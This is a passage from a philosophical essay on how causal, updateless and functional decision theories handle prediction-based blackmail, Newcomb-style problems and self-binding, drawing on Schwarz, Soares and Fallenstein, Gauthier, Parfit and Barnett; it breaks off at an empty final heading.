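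### Deliberating until beliefs settle

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer act on the beliefs he held before he started deliberating. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the buyer must choose an option that has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when he knows which way he is leaning. If he is about to buy one box, he should think that the seller probably foresaw this and left it empty, so the other box looks better. If he is about to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday.

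Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes this kind of deliberation as a loop. The agent calculates the value of each option, becomes more confident that he will take the best one, revises his beliefs about the prediction to match, and repeats this until nothing changes. Solomon shows that the loop doesn't lead an ordinary CDT agent to take the $40 envelope in Spencer's Room 2 or to keep his dollar in the Adversarial Offer. In the Adversarial Offer, buying one box or the other always seems at least 50 cents better than buying nothing, so he becomes ever more certain that he will buy one, and ends up thinking he is equally likely to buy either.

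The outcome then depends on whether the seller can predict how the buyer will break the tie. If the buyer is a computer program and she has his code, she probably can. Schwarz accepts that the problem then has no stable solution. He finds declining intuitively better than buying, but he could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, CDT no longer recommends buying, but it doesn't recommend declining either.

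In the same post, Schwarz discusses a case by Dmitri Gallow that is harder to escape in this way. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (B for A, C for B, A for C). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 debt in the one before it. Suppose the agent has taken A. If the predictor expected him to keep it, A is empty and B contains $100. If she expected him to swap, A contains the debt and B is empty. Either way B is worth $100 more, so a CDT agent pays $60 for it, and will almost certainly find it empty. Further deliberation doesn't change his mind about the swap. Schwarz finds this case more troubling, and falls back on the defence that causal decision theorists give in Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor put worse contents in the CDT agent's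 box than she would have put in an evidential decision theorist's.

Solomon's defence is that a CDT agent may be averse to risk, giving good outcomes less weight than their probability. In his main example the weight is the square of the probability, so an even chance counts as only a quarter. If the predictor is 90% reliable, deliberation then leaves the agent about 85% confident that he will take the $40 envelope. The same caution helps much less in the Adversarial Offer. A box that is full with probability q is now worth 3q² − 1 dollars, which is positive when q is above 58%. But the more the buyer expects to decline, the more likely both boxes are to be full. If the seller's mistakes fall equally on the other two possibilities, the buyer ends up only about 5% confident that he will decline. He would have to be much more cautious to keep his dollar most of the time.

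### Learning from losses

A buyer who has lost money on 100 offers will keep buying. He knew from the start that the seller was right 75% of the time, so the losses don't surprise him. They may change his estimate of how likely each box is to be full, but the argument for buying works for every such estimate. The losses are evidence that the boxes he buys tend to be empty, but the causal calculation leaves out this connection between his choice and the contents. The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday already knows how much he can expect to lose by buying, but he can use that knowledge only to pay to avoid the offer.

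Experience helps the buyer against a seller who predicts from his past purchases. If she always expected him to repeat his last purchase, he could alternate between the boxes and make $2 each time. But a seller who reads his reasoning before she fills the boxes can allow for whatever he has learned.

### Refusing to bet against a predictor

Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, questions whether the agent in Spencer's choice between the envelope and the two boxes should have any exact probabilities to calculate with. She may have good evidence that the predictor is usually right, and so know how likely a box is to be empty if she takes it. But this doesn't tell her the unconditional probability that the box is empty. Borchert argues that she shouldn't assign a precise value to that probability. Without one, she can't calculate a causal expected utility,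 so CDT doesn't tell her to reject the envelope. He accepts that CDT would then give no explicit answer in Newcomb's problem either, unless one adds a separate principle that an agent should never choose an option that is worse in every possible state of the world.

Oesterheld and Conitzer had suggested a way to decide under this kind of uncertainty. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one under which box 1 is probably empty and another under which box 2 is, and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Buying either box then looks worse than buying neither, so he keeps his dollar. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gets him $1,000 more under every set of probabilities.

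This reply is probably the most promising for somebody who wants to keep the rest of CDT, but it replaces the rule of maximising expected utility with a more pessimistic one. The same pessimism could make the buyer refuse to buy either of two boxes from a harmless stranger who had put $3 in one of them and wasn't predicting anybody, although tossing a coin to choose one would gain him 50 cents on average. The reply also doesn't help against Mechanical Blackmail, because once the program is running, the victim is certain that paying will cost $1,000 and refusing will cost $1,000,000.

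## Binding oneself in advance, and why that protection is incomplete

A victim who follows CDT pays a predictor because the demand has already arrived. If she had seen it coming, she should, by CDT's standard, have made paying impossible. Suppose that the 50 blackmailers of the previous section will study Ann's reasoning tomorrow, and that today somebody offers her an unbreakable contract never to pay any of them. Signing it will cause the blackmailers to find that she won't pay. Her expected loss falls from $50,000 to $5,000, so as a CDT agent she should pay up to $45,000 for the contract. Similarly, if a perfect predictor has yet to examine her for Newcomb's problem, she should pay up to $999,000 for a device that will make her take one box.

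Such an offer is worthless if it comes too late. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, puts the deadline at the point where the predictor has gathered the information she uses, which can be long before she makes her forecast.

A CDT agent needs more than a firm resolution to bind itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of "binding". An agent may have an extra option now that settles the later outcome, as Ann's contract does, or it may have the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. Only the extra option helps a CDT agent, because using willpower to carry out a plan to refuse would mean choosing against CDT at the moment of refusal. The contract avoids this conflict because it leaves Ann nothing to decide. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes this kind of binding as the agent turning its future self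 into an automaton.

Binding can help even when nobody is making predictions. Meacham discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, at ever shorter intervals, making infinitely many offers within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

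Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that such cases exploit agents who can't bind themselves, and that the agents' decision theory is not at fault. Meacham rejects this defence, comparing it to the earlier idea that a theory is not to blame for bad results that arise only when agents can't choose at random. The defence also doesn't help an agent who has no binding device and still has to act. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, points out that suitable devices may be hard to identify or obtain.

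### Rewriting oneself before and after being copied

A computer program that can rewrite itself has an unusually powerful way to bind its future behavior. Soares and Fallenstein use such a program to show how CDT's advice changes over time.

| Time | What happens | What CDT favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Becoming an agent that will cooperate |
| 2 | Somebody copies the agent | |
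| 3 | Each of the two agents may rewrite itself | Remaining an agent that will defect |
| 4 | They play a single prisoner's dilemma | Defecting |

At time 1, the agent is in the same position as the programmer who writes the code before the copying. If it makes itself a cooperator, both later players will get 2 instead of 1, so it should be willing to give up almost a full point for the chance to do this. If it misses that chance, each of the two agents at time 3 treats the other as beyond its influence and still prefers to defect, so neither rewrites itself as a cooperator.

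The agent wants the same things at both times, but by time 3 it can no longer affect the other player. The change it makes at time 1 must also cover time 3, because if it altered only the final move and kept following CDT until then, each copy would switch that move back to defection at time 3.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, at any time t, CDT favours becoming an agent that always does what would have looked best at time t by the causal calculation. Such an agent does well against forecasts based on information gathered after t, but no better than before against forecasts based on earlier information. Suppose an agent rewrites itself in this way on 1 March. If a predictor scans it on 2 March, it will take one box. If she scanned it on 28 February, it will take both, even if she doesn't fill the boxes until April, because on 1 March it could no longer affect her scan.

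Even early binding can leave an agent worse off, as Schwarz shows with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but the demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she has found that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge case, since this costs nothing. People who have bound themselves to take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and the others leave with $1,001,000. Binding gains Ann $999,000 if she faces the original problem and loses her $1,000,000 if she faces the Revenge case, so it is worthwhile if the original is even slightly more likely. Schwarz thinks we can't say which is more likely. But people often offer opportunities to those they judge trustworthy, and seldom reward anyone for being ready to exploit them, so more real situations probably resemble the original problem.

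### A blackmailer with the original code

Retro Blackmail, also from Soares and Fallenstein, depends on the time limit. As in Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. This time the researcher has the agent's *original* code. Before the researcher decides, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse. The researcher knows this and must work out from the original code whether the agent will install it.

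If the original code leads the agent to install the patch, the researcher will foresee this and leave the virus alone. But a CDT agent doesn't install it. Let r be the probability it assigns to the researcher predicting payment and releasing the virus. Since the prediction rests on code that the agent can't change, r is the same whatever it does now. In millions of dollars, its expected losses are

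without the patch: 100r

with the patch: 150r

The agent therefore never expects the patch to help. If r is 1, the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the patch, according to Soares and Fallenstein. It would then pay the researcher another $100 million, while an agent disposed to install the patch would lose nothing. If the agent is certain that the researcher will predict refusal, r is 0 and the agent is indifferent to the patch.

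Offering the patch before the researcher obtains the code makes no difference, because a later patch doesn't alter the original code. The agent could protect itself by destroying every copy of that code before the theft, and a CDT agent would pay to do this. People have no source code, but Ann would be in a similar position if a blackmailer had a psychological profile of her at twenty that accurately indicated which resolutions she would make at forty.

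### Is the blackmailer's model independent of the agent?

Soares and Fallenstein write out the agent's reasoning as a monologue, in which it describes the choices of the researcher's model as independent of its own. They are causally independent, since installing the patch doesn't change what the researcher finds in the old code, but they are strongly correlated. If the agent learned that it was going to install the patch, it should conclude that the model would do so too. A CDT agent can accept all of this and still refuse the patch, because under CDT such a correlation is no reason to choose an act. Its refusal therefore needn't involve any false belief about the researcher.

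Some critics object that CDT makes the agent consider impossible situations. Soares (2014), in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, points out that a CDT agent playing against its exact copy considers cases in which identical programs produce different outputs. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that CDT requires anything impossible. He says that an agent who imagines taking one box is imagining its own decision procedure producing that choice.

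This answer works well for a person facing a fallible predictor. It is less convincing when the researcher runs the agent's own deterministic code on the same input. If that code produced a different output, the result of the researcher's run would change along with the agent's choice. The agent's choice could change alone only if its hardware failed to follow the code. Such a malfunction is possible, but it seems a strange basis for the agent's decision.

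A reader of Soares's article suggested removing the impossible outcomes before applying CDT. In Retro Blackmail, the agent would then either install the patch and lose nothing or not install it and lose $100 million. Another reader answered that many of the unwanted outcomes are only very improbable, so one can't simply delete them, and that a rule for deciding which to delete would amount to recognising logical dependence. The resulting theory would no longer be CDT.

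A CDT agent might still install the patch if it suspects that it is the researcher's model. Suppose the researcher makes the forecast by running a simulation that can't tell whether it is the real agent and that cares about the real agent's money. If the agent is the simulation, installing the patch causes the researcher to withhold the virus, which saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, installing the patch costs at most $50 million. It should therefore install the patch if it puts the probability of being the simulation above one third. But the agent has no reason for this suspicion if the researcher can predict its choice by analysing its code, without simulating its experience.

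### Keeping to a plan without a device

Burgess and James Joyce, both defenders of CDT, accept that a rational person will want to be committed to one choice before the prediction and will have reason to make the other choice after it. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the situation to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich man who is good at reading intentions will give you $1,000,000 at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning, which would make you ill for a day but have no lasting effects. Whether you drink it has no effect on the money. According to Burgess, you can have a reason to intend to drink it without having a reason to drink it. But you can hardly intend to drink it if you know you will have no reason to do so in the morning.

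The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this division between plan and act. In his 1990 theory of resolute choice, an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even if a different act would look better when reconsidered later. He regarded contracts and similar devices as second best because they cost money and limit the agent's freedom. Andreou likewise thinks that if a rational agent can be resolute, paying for a device may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the same benefit.

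Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, applies this idea to the toxin. He says everyone agrees that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin at eight, if this were the only way to get the million. Simply making up your mind to drink it would be easier. He therefore thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". On his view, we should judge a way of deliberating by everything that follows from using it, including the opportunities it opens up, and an act is rational if it comes from the best way of deliberating.

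But Gauthier thinks that an agent has reason to carry out a plan, however good it looked at the start, only if she will still do better by carrying it out than she would have done with no such plan. Hume's farmers pass this test. At the standard payoffs, the farmer who has received help gets 2 by returning it, as he sincerely assured his neighbour he would. He would get 3 by breaking his word, but the test compares the 2 with the 1 he would have got without the assurance, since his neighbour would not have helped him.

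A single threat normally fails the test. Gauthier imagines a man who threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops helping. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the man with no usable lane, so he would have been better off never making the threat and maintaining the lane alone. Gauthier had earlier held that the man should carry out the threat if it had been reasonable to make it. He gave up this view because the threat's failure is new information showing that the plan didn't work.

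A resolution to refuse blackmail resembles a threat, because it succeeds when the agent never has to act on it. Gauthier allows that a costly response can be rational as part of a general policy, if the policy as a whole leaves the agent better off. Suppose Ann's policy of refusal has spared her two demands of $400, and a third blackmailer mistakenly threatens her for the same amount. Refusing him will cost her $1,000, but without the policy she would have paid $1,200 in all, so by Gauthier's test she should refuse.

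The test gives the opposite result in Mechanical Blackmail. If one of the 50 blackmailers threatens Ann by mistake, refusing will cost her $1,000,000, while paying all 50 would have cost only $50,000. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if the person making it would lose more by carrying it out than the whole policy could gain, and thinks a rational person can't sincerely make one. For the same reason, Ann can't sincerely resolve to refuse these blackmailers. They will see that she would pay, and will threaten her. Gauthier's view thus leaves her unprotected, although a policy of refusing had the better expected result.

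### Does the reason last?

Critics of resolute choice object that any reason Ann had for planning to refuse is gone by the time she has to choose, because the plan was meant to prevent a demand that has now been made. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and is certain that nothing similar will happen again. He thinks this person should obviously pay, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

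Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes the same objection to Gauthier. Two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who reasonably makes himself disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die. On his revised view, ignoring it need not be rational, because the disposition has turned out to be a mistake.

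Parfit replies with a changed story, in which ignoring threats saved the victim's life some time ago and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has given him extra years of life, so by the revised test he should still act on it and die rather than give up a coconut. Parfit thinks that a past benefit is no reason to accept death now. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be beneficial *at the time of acting*, but this would undermine his case for keeping promises. Once somebody has benefited from making a promise, he may do better to lose his trustworthiness just long enough to break it.

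Parfit agrees that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that acting on it must then be rational too. He cites an argument by Shelly Kagan against this inference. Suppose the ordinary theory of self-interest implies that people should adopt Gauthier's theory. The two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, its implications are no evidence for Gauthier's. The same argument applies to CDT, so if CDT implies that an agent should rewrite itself to follow another theory, that doesn't show the other theory is correct.

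Gauthier objects that views like Parfit's make rational deliberation defeat its own purpose, since a person has to outwit her own rationality to get what she wants. He thinks we should prefer an account of rationality that avoids this if we can find one. His own account avoids it only partly, because an agent might need to make an apocalyptic threat to get what she wants. If Ann has no binding device and is convinced by Parfit, a blackmailer who understands her reasoning will expect her to pay.

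### Wanting to refuse

CDT takes an agent's desires as given, so another way to make Ann refuse is to change what she wants. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent who is proud or vengeful enough will refuse a blackmailer because she would rather suffer the damage than submit. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as anger can help people by making their commitments believable. Schwarz recommends the work of Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn on the evolutionary side of the subject.

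Ann's aversion to submitting has to outweigh the difference between the damage and the demand. In the earlier photographs example, the demand is $400 and the damage is $1,000, so she must be willing to give up more than $600 to avoid submitting. In Mechanical Blackmail the figure is $999,000. Concern for others can have a similar effect in a single prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a CDT agent cooperates if she values each unit of the other's payoff more than half as much as a unit of her own. This holds whatever the other player does, even if the other is her exact copy.

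This remedy avoids Parfit's objection, because when the demand arrives, Ann most wants to refuse. But a proud agent suffers the full damage if a blackmailer threatens her by mistake, or threatens everyone without trying to predict their responses, in which case her pride does nothing to prevent the threat. It would be better to resent only threats that depend on a prediction, but a victim may not know which kind she is facing. A vengeful streak also helps blackmailers, since it makes their threats credible.

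A new desire, like any other precommitment, protects an agent only if it is acquired early enough. If pride was already part of the agent's original code, the researcher in Retro Blackmail will foresee a refusal and not deploy the virus. If the agent is offered pride only after the researcher has obtained that code, it will decline for the same reason that it declines the patch. Pride also doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where nobody is making a threat. Schwarz's proud and caring agent would still take both boxes, though Schwarz thinks this matters little because such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

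## Choosing a policy instead of an act: how updateless theories refuse blackmail

A contract, a patch or a streak of pride protects Ann only if she has it before the blackmailer studies her, and she still makes her decisions by CDT. Some theorists would rather change the decision rule so that she refuses without any preparation. Their theories make two separate changes to CDT. First, Ann picks a whole policy by how good it looks before she observes anything, then follows it whatever she observes. Second, she counts logical dependence as well as causation when working out what a choice would lead to.

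### Two changes to the causal rule

Given an observation o, CDT ranks each act d by

E[ U | do(D = d), O = o ]

For the first change, let π be a policy, and let Π be a node in the causal graph that represents the agent's policy. With the notation simplified, MacDermott and colleagues write the new quantity as

E[ U | do(Π = π) ]

The agent finds the policy with the highest value and does whatever that policy prescribes for o. The observation can still affect what the agent does, because a policy may prescribe different acts for different observations, but it no longer affects how the policies rank. MacDermott and colleagues stress that the agent must drop the observation from the formula as well as switch from acts to policies. If Ann ranked policies while taking the blackmailer's demand as given, a policy of paying would still rank highest.

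The second change alters the graph and keeps the formula. Every arrow in an ordinary causal graph stands for a physical influence, but in what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal model, arrows can also run from an algorithm to everything that computes it. So if the agent supposes that its algorithm gives a different output, the output of every copy also changes in the model, as does the forecast of a predictor who works through the same reasoning.

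The table shows the effect of each change separately. The middle case is Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The agent sees that the second box is full, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in it only if she expected the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The last two columns follow the classification by MacDermott and colleagues, and the blackmail column applies the same formulas.

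| Theory | Mechanical Blackmail, after the demand | Newcomb's problem with a visible million | Single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Take both boxes | Defect |
| CDT with policies | Refuse | Take one box | Defect |
| CDT with logical dependence | Pay | Take both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT with both changes | Refuse | Take one box | Cooperate |

Ranking policies doesn't help against a copy, because the players observe nothing before they choose, and in an ordinary causal graph neither player's policy influences the other's. Accounting for logical dependence isn't enough against a blackmailer, because the agent still treats the demand as fixed. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, an agent who would take one box on seeing the million wins $990,010 on average, while one who would take both wins $11,000.

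Wei Dai combined the two changes in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which has access to its own source code and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as

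EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a policy that assigns an output to every possible input, E is a possible course of events, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best policy, f\*, without looking at its input X, and then returns f\*(X). People came to call this updateless decision theory, or UDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented it in a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An FDT agent who has observed x chooses the act a with the highest value of

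E[ U | do(FDT(x) = a) ]

where FDT(x) is the output of the agent's own decision function when its input is x. (The full formula also lists the agent's probabilities and its graph as inputs.) The formula seems to evaluate single acts, but x appears in it only as an input to the function. The observation therefore tells the agent which output it is choosing, without ruling out scenarios in which it would have observed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, and think the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

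### Refusing Mechanical Blackmail, step by step

Suppose that Ann follows FDT and receives the demand in Mechanical Blackmail. She can pay $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 of damage. She first supposes that her decision function outputs "pay" when she sees such a demand. The blackmailer's forecast depends on the same function, so the blackmailer expects payment and starts the program, and Ann loses $1,000. She then supposes that the function outputs "refuse". The blackmailer now starts the program only by mistake, with some probability ε, and Ann's expected loss is

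ε × $1,000,000

She refuses if ε is below 0.1%, the threshold given earlier (the amount demanded divided by the damage). She refuses even after receiving the demand, and even if she is certain that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the rule with an error rate of 0.09%, at which the agent refuses because refusing costs her $900 on average. They add that she should pay if the rate is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost her only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which makes the expected loss $1,100.

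The threshold assumes that the blackmailer threatens everybody who would pay. If she threatens a payer only with probability m, paying costs m times the demand, and the condition for refusing becomes

ε / m < demand / damage

An FDT agent therefore refuses only if refusing makes threats much rarer. If the blackmailer threatens everyone without trying to predict their responses, ε equals m, and an FDT agent pays, as a CDT agent does.

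Even a few such indiscriminate blackmailers can make paying the better policy. Suppose Ann might meet any of 100 blackmailers with the stakes of Mechanical Blackmail, of whom 99 forecast perfectly and one threatens everybody. If she can't tell them apart, paying all of them costs her $100,000, while refusing costs her $1,000,000 because of the one who doesn't forecast. If she can tell them apart, the best policy is to pay the indiscriminate one and refuse the rest.

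### Versions closer to CDT, and Retro Blackmail

Meacham's 2010 article on binding proposed a theory that makes the first change without requiring the second. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis written at Oxford, sets out the formula. If the agent knows what its initial credences are, it comes down to

EU(π) = Σ IC(o : π) · U(o)

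where o is now an outcome and IC gives the probabilities the agent ought to assign if it had no evidence whatever. Meacham used the colon so that the formula could be read either causally or evidentially. His agent chooses one policy for every decision problem it could ever face. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why a rational agent should go back to its initial credences. For Ann, the existence of blackmailers is itself something she has learned. She would have to set that knowledge aside and rank her policies by how common she would have expected blackmailers to be.

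Barnett keeps the agent's present credences and changes only the point at which it intervenes. In policy-based CDT, the value of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = πₐ)) · U(o)

where πₐ means being the kind of agent that does a in the present problem. All the arrows in the graph are physical causes. In Mechanical Blackmail, what kind of agent Ann is influences the forecast, so she refuses.

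The harder test is Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher makes the forecast from the agent's original code. FDT and UDT agents refuse to pay, because their choice and the researcher's forecast both depend on the same algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a version of CDT that only chooses policies would still pay, since nothing the agent adopts now can physically influence the old code. Barnett disagrees. In his proposal, the policy node represents the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's way of deciding, which here is the original code. That code physically caused both the agent's later behaviour and the researcher's forecast. An agent that evaluates its options by supposing that the original code had been different will therefore refuse to pay, and will install the patch if it gets the chance.

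Barnett's version gives the right result, but it may not preserve much of CDT. A causal decision theorist will say that the agent cannot affect its original code today, just as it cannot affect the researcher's forecast. Barnett uses causation to work out the consequences of a policy, but not to decide what the agent may treat as up to it.

Under policy-based CDT, the right choice also depends on where an algorithm came from. If a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it, the writing caused both agents' behaviour, so they cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. If the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write identical programs, each agent has its own policy node and defects. FDT agents cooperate in both cases. By the same reasoning, a policy-based CDT agent would pay a blackmailing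 researcher who had arrived at its code independently.

Choosing by policy can also go wrong when an agent hasn't kept to its policy in the past. Barnett describes someone who can buy a gym membership for $600 that is worth $550 to her. Last year she could have registered early for a $100 discount, and she thinks the probability that she did is p. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. If she now carries out the rest of that plan, she joins even when she is almost sure she never registered. She should join only if p is at least one half, because her expected gain from joining is 100p − 50 dollars. Barnett gets this answer by treating two policies as different only if they prescribe different acts in the present problem, which keeps the buyer's doubt about whether she registered in the calculation.

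### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

FDT raises a problem about logic that CDT doesn't. To compare her options, Ann has to work out what would happen if her decision function output "pay" for a given input. But if the function in fact outputs "refuse" for that input, it is logically impossible for it to output "pay", just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that tries to choose the best policy by searching for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each one. In Retro Blackmail the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0 and finds none, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's copy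 of the algorithm would also refuse, and it adopts that policy.

The procedure can go wrong because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. Suppose somebody uses it to find the best choice for a simple program that always outputs "Low", where "High", "Medium" and "Low" would lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program doesn't output "Medium", and therefore also that *if* it outputs "Medium", the payoff is 3. The procedure may then recommend "Medium". Soares and Fallenstein explain that the procedure can't make this mistake about its own choices. If it proved that it would not adopt a certain policy, it would adopt that policy, and the proof would be false. But running the procedure still requires determining whether proofs exist in cases where no computer could find out, and it can't yet deal with chance.

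FDT avoids the search for proofs by assuming that the agent already has a graph of the logical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that constructing such a graph from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a good account of impossible suppositions.

A further worry for Schwarz is that an agent who supposes that its function gives a different output, while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, has inconsistent beliefs, so its degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. Schwarz also finds it unclear what else the agent should hold fixed. If Ann supposes that FDT recommends paying this blackmailer, she needs to know whether its advice in other problems would stay the same. If not, she might pay here because of the benefits of acting quite differently elsewhere.

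Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that nobody has proved or refuted, even though either the claim or its negation is impossible. People also notice when somebody is predicting them, and have some idea how their own conduct relates to the prediction. An agent can therefore plausibly reason about its options before it has worked out which one it will take, but these examples don't show what probabilities it should use. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how FDT agents could find out what they need to know.

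MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, also objects that the theory is deeply indeterminate. Its advice depends on which other systems are running the agent's algorithm, and there may be no clear fact about that. Soares and Fallenstein had themselves asked how to treat a program that is written in a different language, is too obscure for anyone to recognise as the same algorithm, or matches the agent's choice only 80% of the time. The problem is acute with human blackmailers. If Bob predicts Ann's response from a general impression of her character, it is hard to say whether he is computing her decision function at all.

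An agent may be able to refuse blackmail without any impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who refuses, which is an ordinary claim that might have been true or false. Barnett's theory works in roughly this way. MacDermott and colleagues also describe an updateless version of evidential decision theory, which ranks policies by

E[ U | Π = π ]

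Ann needs only records of how people with different policies have fared to use this theory. If refusers receive far fewer demands, she refuses. Under this theory, she also refuses in XOR Blackmail, unlike under ordinary evidential decision theory, because before the letter arrives her policy is no evidence about whether she has termites. If she has them with probability p, a policy of paying costs her an extra $1,000 × (1 − p) on average and gains her nothing. MacDermott and colleagues think this theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The problem of impossible suppositions is therefore an objection to one way of linking a policy to a forecast, and someone who wants to refuse blackmail can use another.

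### Do refusers really do better?

A more basic objection applies to every theory that ignores the demand when ranking policies. Such a theory can recommend refusing even when, as in Schwarz's example, paying $1 would save the victim from ruin. MacAskill appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says roughly that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. Ann violates this principle if she refuses in Mechanical Blackmail, because she knows she would lose less by paying.

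The $1 example is less damaging to FDT than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million refusers. No human blackmailer could plausibly be that accurate, so an FDT agent would pay in any realistic version of the case. But Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, and with enough reliability the two theories disagree.

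A reader of Schwarz's post quotes a reply from LessWrong that the person considering the demand can't assume she is real. She may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and if she is going to refuse, she very probably is one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself. The LessWrong reply has some force if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of the victim, but much less if he has only read her letters.

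A better defence of refusing is that refusers end up richer, although this depends on the comparison group. Against the 50 blackmailers described earlier, a refuser expects to lose a tenth as much as a payer. But among people who receive a demand, a refuser loses a thousand times as much as a payer.

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thinks it is somewhat more adequate to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one. His test leaves out the benefit of keeping a theory's followers out of bad situations, which the population average counts in full. Which test a person finds appropriate will probably depend on whether she thinks Ann should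 pay.

The same disagreement is starker when a policy does nothing to prevent a bad situation. Barnett discusses a case that Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, in which a wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks Ann for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $5 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth

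½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50

An agent who sticks to the policy that looked best before the toss will therefore hand over the $5 after seeing tails. In the blackmail cases, a refuser can say that her disposition usually prevents the demand. Here the coin would have landed tails whatever Ann was like, and paying benefits her only in a situation she knows didn't arise. Anyone who defends paying because it does better on average is counting the million she would have won on heads, and a critic will ask why she should still count it once she has seen tails.

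Schwarz also offers a case called Procreation, in which following FDT seems to make people's lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that it would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so according to FDT he should have them. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

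A commenter on the post replied that FDT still does better, because it makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. A family that follows FDT for generations continues, with every member miserable, while a family that follows CDT ends with one contented person. The first family has done better only if failing to be born counts as a loss. No one in the story predicts anyone else's choice, and the father's choice affects the son's decision only because both men use the same theory. In an ordinary causal graph, the son's policy has no influence on his father's, so an agent who chose policies but ignored logical dependence would stay childless.

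### Do predictors reward irrationality?

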